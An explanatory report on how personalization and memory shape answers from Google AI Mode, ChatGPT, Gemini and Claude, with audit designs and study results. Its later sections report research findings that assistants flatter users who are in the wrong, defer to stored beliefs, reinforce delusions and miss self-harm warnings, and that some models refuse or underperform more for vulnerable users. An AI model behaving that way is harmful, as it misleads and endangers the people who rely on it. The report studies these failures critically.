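Google described the March expansion in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) and the May expansion in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). By May, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, but probably far fewer had connected their email, because users have to opt in.

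*A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced the November additions. AI Mode can use spending information from Google Wallet to suggest savings or the best credit card for a purchase. AI Mode can read this information but cannot move money, according to *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (Newsroom America, 2026). Once the Gemini connection arrives, people will be able to start an idea in the Gemini app and continue it in AI Mode. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reports that AI Mode could already see a user's Gemini history.

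Opting in gives people a real choice, but a very coarse one. ChatGPT's memory grows by a few facts at a time as someone talks, whereas connecting Gmail can make ten years of messages available with a few taps, including bank letters, test results and arguments with a former partner. Few people could say what their inbox contains. Google does not train its models directly on the inbox or photo library, but it trains on some prompts and answers, and an answer may contain a detail from an email.

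Some personalization now applies to people who have not connected anything. Newsroom America reports that AI Overviews will also use recent searches, so someone planning a trip can continue where they left off. If those searches come from an earlier session, they count as user data rather than wording. Since May, people have been able to go straight from an AI Overview to a follow-up question in AI Mode.

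A person who types a question into Google may therefore get two of the four cells on one screen: a ranked list of links that user data has hardly changed, and an AI-written answer based on their own history. Personal Intelligence turns some ordinary searches into personalized chat, often for people who never decided to use a chatbot, but it does not by itself make the list of links more personal. A survey that asks people whether they use "search" or "AI" will increasingly miss this overlap.

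Google also plans to put a "Personalization" icon below tailored answers to show the context AI Mode used. A user who sees that it relied on an old preference can correct it by replying "I'm no longer a vegetarian." Unlike ChatGPT's summary page, which shows what the system has about a person in general, the icon would show what went into one particular answer. If the list is complete, researchers could also use it to look for harm in the answers that personal data shaped.

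## How much chat answers differ from one user to another

Two people who ask a chat assistant the same question often get noticeably different answers. Much of the difference is chance, because answers also vary when one person asks twice or when the assistant has no information about the user. Some researchers have measured how much answers vary between real accounts, and others how much they vary between repeats without user data. Because they used different questions and models, the share of the difference that comes from personalization is still unknown.

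### Thirteen questions in 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) provide the main evidence from real accounts in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. ChatGPT users first made sure memory was on.

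For comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same questions to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the companies' developer APIs. A model accessed this way, called the raw model below, has no account, no memory and none of the hidden instructions that a chat product adds.

Nine of the questions each asked for five recommendations, for things such as films, haircuts, restaurants or credit cards. On all nine, the real accounts gave more varied answers than the raw models by each of three measures. When asked which companies the user might like, the raw model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia, an outdoor clothing firm, 91% of the time. The real accounts named them 35% and 37% of the time.

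Search audits count differences between two pages, so the comparable figure for chat is how often two answers differ. If the answers are independent, two from the raw model will differ on whether they include Tesla 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07), and two from real accounts will differ 46% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). Tesla may well be an extreme case, since it was chosen as an illustration.

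The other four questions were multiple choice, two from a medical knowledge test and two about everyday ethics. For one medical question, the real accounts' answers included all four options, even though the correct answer was the same for every user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose questions that the raw model already answered inconsistently, so this result doesn't show how often people get a wrong fact because of their history.

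They also simulated users by giving the raw models one of three things along with the question: a random conversation from a public collection of chat logs, a past conversation on a related subject, or a short profile, such as that of a mayor who wants better public health services. The profiles tended to produce more varied recommendations than real accounts did, while both kinds of conversation produced less varied ones.

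On a longer test of 514 knowledge questions, the researchers compared ten simulated users with ten runs of the raw model. On 23% of the questions, at least one simulated user of GPT-4o mini got an answer that the raw model had never given when the test used random conversations, compared with 13% when it used profiles. For Gemini, the figures were 25% and 22%, and its simulated users also scored consistently lower than the raw model. Ten more runs without user data would also have produced a few new answers, so user data doesn't account for all of these differences.

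The simulations did not use the chat product, so they show that text about a user can by itself change answers a great deal. But a profile of a campaigning mayor is more vivid than most of what ChatGPT saves, and a stranger's unrelated conversation can change the answer to a biology question only by distracting the model.

### Why 93% and 35% can't be set beside Google's 11.7%

The drop from 93% to 35% isn't directly comparable to the 11.7% of Google results that Hannák and colleagues attributed to personalization, because they first subtracted the differences between two fresh accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had each participant ask each question once, so we can't tell from their data how often the same account would have named Tesla on one try and left it out on the next.

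Chat answers vary a lot by chance alone. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity in July 2026, without logging in. They asked each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers to the same question from the same country had an average Jaccard index of 0.60, roughly the overlap between two lists of eight items that share six. The two answers named different items first 32% of the time.

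The simulated voters in the 2020 search audit had different browsing histories and searched from 25 cities, yet their results had an average index of 0.58. So asking a chat assistant the same question twice, when it has no data about the user, changes the list about as much as a different history and city did on Google. This comparison is rough because one study counted the items in an answer and the other counted websites.

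Answers to shopping questions vary even more. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, reports an average overlap between repeats of the same question of 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's recommendations differed between repeats about as much as they differed from those in Google's AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the audit sometimes counted one product as two.

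A chat product also differs from its raw model in ways unrelated to user data, such as hidden instructions and access to web search. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of such differences with memory and chat history switched off. The researchers sent the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching raw models within seconds of each other, five times each. The chat products were on average 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the raw models.

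The chat products were also less consistent than the raw models. Two answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat products and 96.9% of the time in the raw models. The gap was widest for GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose repeated answers disagreed 9.1% of the time inside ChatGPT and 3.5% outside it. When the researchers gave the raw models an approximation of the chat products' hidden instructions, most of the difference in consistency disappeared, but the difference in accuracy hardly changed. The researchers can't rule out that companies use slightly different models in their chat products.

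If the same thing happens with recommendations, part of the variety that Wang, Ho and Koyejo found comes from the chat product rather than from users' histories, but it may not happen. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), the top recommendation changed across six identical runs on four of six questions, both in the chat interface and through a direct connection, though six questions are too few to settle whether recommendations follow the same pattern.

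The choice of questions also raises the chat figure. "What are some companies I might like?" calls for a personal answer, and a model without user data can only offer popular names. A search for "what is gout" gives less reason to tailor the results. A chat product may also have the user's approximate location, which would change its restaurant recommendations even without a stored profile.

The study also had practical problems. About half of the people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot. Four of the 32 ChatGPT conversations that could be checked contained earlier messages, although the researchers had told participants to start afresh. Both companies have also expanded memory since then, so personalization could be stronger today than this study could have detected.

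### Splitting the variation into three parts

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing measurement matters. Suppose researchers compare two answers and calculate the share of recommendations in one that do not appear in the other.

| Where the two answers come from | Recommendations that differ |
|---|---|
| The raw model | 20% |
| The chat product, in two blank accounts | 32% |
| The chat product, in two people's own accounts | 40% |

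The variation between two users then splits into

40 = 20 + (32 − 20) + (40 − 32) = 20 + 12 + 8

The raw model's randomness accounts for 20 points, the interface adds 12 and personalization adds 8. A study with only the first and last rows would find that variation had doubled, and its readers might attribute all 20 extra points to personalization. If the middle row were 22% instead of 32%, personalization would account for 18 of those points and the interface for 2. Wang, Ho and Koyejo measured the equivalent of only the first and last rows, so their results are consistent with either split.

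Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) did measure the noise between runs in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, but they described the user in the question itself. All four work for Unusual, a marketing firm. They had ten invented buyers, such as a solo founder and a vice-president at a large company, ask three configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models for product recommendations. The average Jaccard index was 0.42 to 0.51 between runs for the same buyer, depending on the configuration, and 0.22 to 0.35 between different buyers.

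So the description had a real effect, but about three quarters of the difference between two buyers' lists would have appeared if one buyer had asked twice. That share probably overstates the role of chance slightly, because Jack and colleagues pooled five runs for each list when comparing a buyer with themselves and ten when comparing two buyers. The market leaders stayed on the list for almost everyone, while up to 75% of the mid-sized brands changed. A description typed into a question counts as wording, but memory can put the same sentence into the model's input.

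### An audit that would make the figures comparable

The subtraction that Hannák and colleagues used for Google would also work for chat:

personalization effect = D(with data, without data) − D(without data, without data)

Here D is the average share of items that differ between two answers. The audit could run like this:

1. The researchers choose several hundred questions that make sense both in a search box and in a chat, including questions about health, money and relationships. They need many because stability depends mostly on the individual question. In *Ask Again*, topic, product and country together explained less than 5% of the variance in it.
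2. They recruit people with long histories on both products. Each person's browser sends every question to each product four times at the same moment, twice with user data and twice without. ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chats and Google's "Try without" link come close to supplying the copies without data.
3. They score links and recommendations with the same measure and do the subtraction separately for each product.
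4. People who don't know which answer is which judge whether the differences matter, for example because one answer lacks a warning.

Sending the copies simultaneously matters even more in chat than in search, because an assistant with memory could carry the first copy of a question into every later chat. The researchers would have to delete each test conversation before sending the next question. The second copy with user data shows whether memory makes the answers one person gets more consistent, as it might if the assistant always starts from the same remembered detail, such as an underwater camera.

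This audit would measure the size of the effect but not show which facts cause it, because real users differ in too many ways at once. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes sock puppet accounts run by AI agents. These can behave more like real people than scripted accounts do, while researchers still control their histories. Another option is to remove one memory at a time. In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers with and without a single memory, using requests where the memory should help, where it should make no difference and where using it would be a mistake.

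### Accuracy, refusals and stereotypes

A solo founder and a vice-president may well need different software, so giving them different recommendations can be good. But an assistant that is less accurate or less helpful for some kinds of people is harder to defend.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three leading models of the time were more likely to give inaccurate or untruthful answers, or to refuse to answer, when users had weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

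OpenAI got a more reassuring result the same year when it tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that answers were equally good whatever gender, race or ethnicity a name suggested. Names led to answers that reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. These stereotypes were most likely in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

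OpenAI was assessing its own product and used GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. A first name is also a much weaker cue than a profile with someone's job, health and goals. The 0.1% is good evidence that names alone did little harm, but it is limited evidence about the effects of memory as a whole.

More recent work has found differences that users would struggle to notice. For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek build 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. Personal websites for older people were more likely to include a photo gallery, and men's sites used more blue. Online shops for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript, the code that makes a page interactive, although the requested features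 were the same.

Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. The participants mostly thought of personalization as affecting a site's content, and much less its design or code. A woman who got a simpler shop website would have no reason to suspect that a man would have got a different one.

Checking the text of an answer may not be enough either. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), models mentioned the user's nationality more often in their reasoning than in their final responses, by 21.6 percentage points. A mention in the reasoning doesn't prove that nationality changed the code, but someone who read only the response would often not know the model had considered it.

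In a preliminary experiment in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), GPT-5.1's answers became more stereotyped when researchers added simulated memories of a user's values, such as "this user strongly values family", to a demographic profile. Memory might be expected to have the opposite effect, because a model that knows a person has less need to guess from their age or nationality. The paper's explanation is that such values are more common in some groups, so the memories reinforced the model's guess about the user's group. Memories of what someone did last week might work differently.

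### Using the wrong memories and neglecting the right ones

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models ignore a remembered preference when it doesn't suit the request. For example, a sensible assistant would ignore a user's preference for music with a strong rhythm when they ask for something to help them fall asleep. They paired requests with remembered preferences and asked whether each preference should be ignored, should add something to the answer or should determine it.

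When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people got it right 86% of the time. The models did far worse, even though their instructions told them to check whether the memory applied:

| Who chose | Irrelevant preferences correctly ignored |
|---|---|
| Humans | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% |

In another version, the models received three to eight irrelevant preferences at once. People correctly dismissed all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in almost none.

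Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table only partly supports this, since Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four, did worst. All four are well behind the models people use at the end of 2026. The test used multiple-choice questions and preferences designed for the test, so 12% isn't the rate at which irrelevant preferences spoiled GPT-5's answers to real users.

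The problem does occur in real products. The researchers collected failures from a large commercial assistant and fixed about 80% of them with a method that first works out what the user probably wants. *OP-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of excessive personalization, points to two causes. The memory systems it tested retrieved even completely irrelevant memories, and the models then gave them too much weight. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), a user's profile in memory changed models' answers on a test of emotional understanding, where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

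Sometimes the mistake happens earlier, when the assistant decides what to store. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague's farewell dinner. The assistant wrongly records the user as vegetarian, and three weeks later it refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. Users reviewed the 1,079 possible memories in the researchers' benchmark and thought 27.8% should not be stored. They rejected about 10% as false, and only 1% as an invasion of privacy.

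Assistants also sometimes fail to use relevant facts they can recall about a user. An assistant might recall that a user has a peanut allergy and still recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 invented preferences and personal facts. They asked each system to recall a fact and then, in a separate session, to give advice that should take it into account. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of what they could recall, and they did worst on facts about health and therapy.

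The best system recalled the fact 99.5% of the time when the user had stated it directly, but 56% of the time when it had only come up in passing, for example in an email the user wanted polished. When the fact had only come up in passing, no system's advice reflected it in more than 43% of cases, so a man who had mentioned his kidney disease only in an email he wanted polished would probably still get the generic answer about ibuprofen.

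## Whether memory makes harm to individual users more likely

Memory often makes an assistant more likely to side with a user who is in the wrong, but researchers have not shown that people come to more harm as a result. In a large trial, people who spent five days talking to an assistant with memory differed little from people whose assistant had none. Other studies suggest that assistants with more information about vulnerable users give them safer answers. Adding memory therefore probably raises the risk of some harms and lowers the risk of others, but nobody has measured its effect on the most serious ones.

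### How memory could make things worse

In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin, who studies psychosis at King's College London, describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot shows signs of empathy and reinforces whatever the user believes, however outlandish. Memory could keep such a loop going for months. For the woman who complains to an assistant about her sister, it might work like this:

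1. She tells the assistant that her sister always belittles her.
2. The assistant saves a note that her sister is unkind.
3. After the next quarrel, the model reads the note and assures her that she did nothing wrong.
4. She feels understood and confides more, which adds to the notes.

A search engine can't easily complete this loop, because it lists pages that other people wrote for a general audience.

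The donated ChatGPT records support the second step, since ChatGPT saved most of its notes without being asked. The third step can happen without memory, because language models tend to agree with people. Memory makes the loop more dangerous only if models agree more when they have stored information, or if people respond by confiding more or relying more on the answers.

### Agreement with people who are in the wrong

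*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree with a user more when they have information from that user's real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had. The researchers rewrote the posts as requests for advice that any student might send, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?"

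Five models answered these requests with no other information, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile (a summary of the student based on that history). An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
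|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the person about 30% of the time without a memory profile and roughly 75% of the time with one. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profiles, mattered more than the facts the profiles revealed about the student. The chat histories contained the same facts in more detail but had a much smaller effect in three of the five models. Even unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

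Users of a chat product normally get the data and the instruction together, so the combined effect matters most to them. The distinction is important to a company because it might be able to keep the memory and remove most of the flattery by rewriting the instruction.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant political explanations towards a user's views, which is probably the closest that chat comes to Pariser's original filter bubble. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each answer reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the history, the student rated its answers a quarter to half a point closer to their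 own views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred students' politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude did so in 45%.

Political mirroring therefore seems to require specific knowledge of the user, while almost any added text can increase agreement in personal advice. The political test did not include memory profiles, so their effect on political mirroring is unknown.

Researchers at Meta have since tried to separate the effect of the user's own details from the effect of personal material in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement out of a model on behalf of a particular invented person. They counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. A model that agrees with a correct claim does not lose marks. Across 14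 models, the results depended heavily on what came before the message:

| What the model received first | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person writing | +6.97 points |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| The right profile, followed by a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
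| A long technical conversation | −1.45 points |

A profile of the wrong person looks like a profile of the right one, so the difference in agreement between them must come from how well the details fit the user. This comparison gives stronger evidence than the student experiment did that user data itself makes models more agreeable. Personal material in general also has some effect, since agreement rose even when the conversation came from a different invented person.

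The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. The average may overstate the effect in ordinary use, because each test message was written to suit the person in the profile, while most requests have much less to do with what an assistant has stored.

The way people phrased their messages mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% of messages from people who seemed open to it. This 20-point difference is about three times the effect of a matched profile. Someone who writes "don't lecture me" may therefore get a more flattering answer from an assistant that knows nothing about them than an open-minded person gets from one that has kept notes on them for months.

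*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figure. The researchers gave 18 models invented memories of a user's beliefs, then asked a neutral question that called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the stored beliefs in 97% of cases. But the researchers had used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. The 97% therefore measures performance on hard cases rather than how often memory spoils an answer in ordinary use. Switching the memories off reduced the failures substantially, so memory did contribute to them.

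Models failed most often, 94.9% of the time on average, when a question invited them to confirm how users saw themselves. By subject, failure rates ranged from 88.9% for health to 98.6% for money. GPT-5.2 had the lowest overall failure rate, at 59%. Another benchmark, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), also treats this "memory-induced sycophancy" as a risk and tests whether assistants correctly choose to ignore, limit, update or use what they remember.

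These experiments all supplied memories to models directly, because outside researchers can't control the memory features of commercial products in the same way. The products could behave differently. Wang and colleagues tested chat products for sycophancy using posts from the same Reddit forum, but with memory switched off.

### What five days with memory did to people

Agreement becomes harmful when people act on it or come to depend on the assistant. A trial of 992 people by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the best test so far of whether memory has these effects. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing subjects such as personal boundaries and how to show affection, with or without personalization.

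The table gives the main results as Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small.

| Outcome | Rise per session without personal data | Extra rise per session with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | 0.03, not significant |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | 0.12 | 0.03, not significant |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation, as participants rated it | 0.12 | 0.04, not significant |
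| Personal disclosures, as counted in their messages | 0.13 | 0.08, p = 0.011 |

Most of the change came from repeated use, even though participants noticed the personalization. They rated the model with memory as considerably more personalized than the one without (d = 0.67).

Disclosure is the one outcome in the table that supports the loop. Disclosures of personal details grew faster among people whose model had memory, which amounted to about 0.4 extra disclosures by the fifth day. But these people didn't consider their conversations more intimate than the other groups did. If the result is real, memory led people to reveal more without noticing. However, this analysis was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the number of tests, and the difference between the groups' averages over all five days, 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, narrowly missed significance after correction.

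The trial also tested whether people would rely on the AI too much. Participants suggested unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered them ideas, some impossible. Those who had used the model with memory accepted no more impossible ideas than the control group, which had used a model without personal data. They did accept about half a plausible idea more on average, again in an exploratory analysis (p = 0.027). Accepting a plausible idea is hardly harmful, but greater trust could be if the advice were bad.

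Other results are evidence against the loop. Early on, both the memory group (d = −0.35) and the survey group (d = −0.41) were reluctant to follow the advice, though the survey group gradually caught up. At the end, the memory group was also less likely than the control group to say that it is acceptable to seek advice (d = −0.23) or care (d = −0.16) from chatbots. Neither form of personalization significantly affected how much people regretted sharing information.

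One possible harm is that people turn to a chatbot instead of to each other. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people than they were before the trial, but the survey group did not show this drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person than one working from a questionnaire. This explanation is speculative, but the result indicates that two ways of using personal data can have different effects on the same outcome.

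An earlier trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, which Akbulut and colleagues discuss, gave some participants an AI with access to previous chats. This had no effect on their social or emotional health, but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend and as conscious.

The DeepMind trial may have missed harms that occur in real products. In a two-day pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they told the models in all groups not to do this. The instruction was ethically right, but it removed one way a personalized assistant might hurt someone. The researchers also assigned the topics and told the model to keep to them, so a participant with a growing obsession had little chance to pursue it.

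The trial was also far too small to detect rare harm. If memory caused a mental health crisis in one of every 1,000 users over five days, a product with hundreds of millions of users would cause hundreds of thousands of crises. Yet there would be a 72% chance (0.999³³⁰) that none of the roughly 330 people in the trial's memory group had one. The trial is good evidence that a week of memory has little effect on the average adult's attachment to a chatbot, but it can't rule out rare, severe harm of the kind that the Molly Russell inquest attributed to a feed.

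### Delusions and self-harm

Some people have developed delusions during long and intense use of chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) identifies three common themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth about reality, a conscious or godlike AI, and an AI that returns the user's love. The article uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause the condition, and it describes the scale of the problem as unclear. People who are becoming psychotic may use chatbots more, which would produce the same association.

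*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, intensified users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. Proving this would not show that memory was to blame, because the allegation concerns the model's behaviour in general. To blame memory, a plaintiff would have to show that the conversations would have gone differently without the stored information. This would be difficult, because memory, very long conversations and a sycophantic model could all have contributed.

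One well-known case shows why the effects of memory and conversational format are hard to separate. Jain and colleagues describe a man who became convinced during a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. Because the current session counts as wording rather than memory here, a case like this belongs mainly to the format effect.

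Assistants can reinforce delusions without stored data. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT models, using another AI to play people with conspiracy theories, grandiose delusions and similar ideas. In the chat product they used temporary chats, so nothing carried over between conversations. ChatGPT-4o still flattered users, raised the emotional stakes and treated delusions as true. It behaved in such harmful ways about three times as much as ChatGPT-5, which itself rarely challenged the user.

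A longer conversation history can make a model behave worse. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm, and had a range of models write new replies to each excerpt. When they put another 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

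A model might become more delusional in longer conversations simply because it copies its earlier delusional replies. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour and still found an effect of length. Every 100 extra messages added about 4 percentage points to delusional behaviour and 6 to behaviour such as declaring romantic feelings. The effects on sycophancy and on helping users to cause harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

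Models differ greatly in how they respond as a conversation goes on. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to a simulated user who believed that reality is a computer simulation, at the first message and after 50 and 116 turns. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, in contrast to the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

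*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. His suspicions about technology gradually turned into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did by day 6. All three repeatedly told him to step away from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognized the problem on days 7 and 14 but never told him to stop talking to them. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, took his ideas at face value for all 30 days.

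The same growing record therefore helped some models recognize the danger but not others. Sterna and colleagues did not test the later messages on their own, so we can't tell how much the record helped. But a gradual decline is hard to see in any single message, and an assistant that forgot each day's conversation would have been less likely to notice it.

None of these audits tested memory that carries over between conversations, where memory may matter most. Someone who starts a new chat with an assistant that has no memory gets a fresh response to their idea. If the assistant has saved "User has discovered a new law of physics", the new chat begins with the delusion already in its context. A short note like this might have more influence than the conversation it came from. In the student experiment, summaries changed three of the five models more than full chat histories did, and in the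 Meta experiment a one-paragraph profile had a larger effect than a long conversation. Researchers could test this by turning the transcripts that Moore and colleagues collected into memory notes, then starting new chats with and without the notes.

### When an assistant needs to know

The case for memory as a safeguard also has experimental support. After finding that generic answers were less safe for vulnerable people, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about a person to the question, and a rater with that person's full profile scored the new answers. For highly vulnerable users, Claude Sonnet 4's safety score rose from 3 out of 7 to almost 4. Scores for low-vulnerability users changed little. The improvement was modest, and the answers for highly vulnerable users still scored about a point lower than they did when the rater knew nothing about the user.

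The question in that experiment included the facts, but memory could supply the same text even if the person didn't mention it. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zaman and Hoque in which a chatbot's accumulated memory could support effective health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling public health systems and long waits for care.

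Information about a user's mental state can also weaken a delusional spiral. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers estimated how delusional a user's language was and had the AI take that estimate into account when replying, which substantially reduced the escalation of delusional language in later turns. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a model that had begun to warn a simulated user with suicidal ideas kept doing so, and by the twelfth turn it was urging the user to call emergency services immediately. In both examples, the model had to use what it had learned about the user to disagree with them.

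Personal information doesn't always improve safety, though. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even truthful and harmless details about a user can distort a model's safety behaviour, so a company can't make memory safe just by removing false or sensitive entries.

An assistant's lack of memory can also endanger users. Suppose a man tells an assistant on Monday that he wants to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat and asks for help with farewell letters to his friends. An assistant without memory might treat the request as coming from someone moving abroad and help him write them, whereas one that had access to Monday's conversation could ask whether he was safe. Switching memory off for vulnerable people, as some critics want, would sometimes remove the only warning sign.

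But an assistant that remembers a crisis will not necessarily respond well to it. Min and colleagues built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 real people and ran 14,256 simulations, each with 60 sessions between a user and an assistant with memory. In most simulations, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through. Three mental health professionals helped define good support after the disclosure.

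The assistant rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often left out things clinicians would expect, such as checking on the person later or planning next steps. It also tended to recommend things before the person was ready for them, especially when recovery had stalled. It gave less premature advice when users brought the crisis up again themselves.

Min and colleagues compared simulations with a crisis to simulations without one, and the assistant had memory in both. They therefore show that memory does not guarantee good support after a crisis, but not whether an assistant without memory would have done better or worse. The assistant was also a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 31B, so a leading commercial product might do better.

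Pulipaka and colleagues tried to limit models to relevant memories by giving them only those whose wording was similar enough to the question. As they tightened this filter, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is not much better than having no memory at all. Instructing the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts struck a better balance.

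*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes dividing memories into compartments instead of giving the model one long list. Sampson and Bogen's purpose-based controls would work similarly. But such a system might file Monday's conversation under health and the farewell letters under writing. The assistant would then help with the letters without retrieving the conversation that should have made it stop and ask.

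## Whether tailoring makes an AI more persuasive

Giving a chatbot data about the person it is talking to usually makes it only slightly more persuasive, at least on political questions. In the largest experiment, personal data moved people less than half a point further on a 100-point scale, whereas a conversation moved them about three points further than a written message did. However, a small experiment on choosing stocks found a much bigger effect from personal data. Nobody seems to have tested an AI that has months of someone's real chats.

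### Search results can sway voters without user data

Search engines can change people's minds without any information about them. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, researched them on a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, while others saw pages favouring a rival there. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased ranking can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias can be hidden from them.

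The 20% refers to growth in the promoted candidate's support. If 50 people in 100 favour a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, support has grown by 20%, although the candidate has gained only ten people in 100.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and got a shift of 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in an earlier version. Warning people about the bias cut the shift to 22.1%. But in 2021, Tim Draws and colleagues found that when search results were balanced overall, their order made no difference to the attitudes of people with mild opinions. They suspected that people adopt whichever view dominates the pages they read. Another reason for caution is that more than half of the 2015 participants were Americans judging an Australian election, so they probably knew little about the candidates beyond what they had just read.

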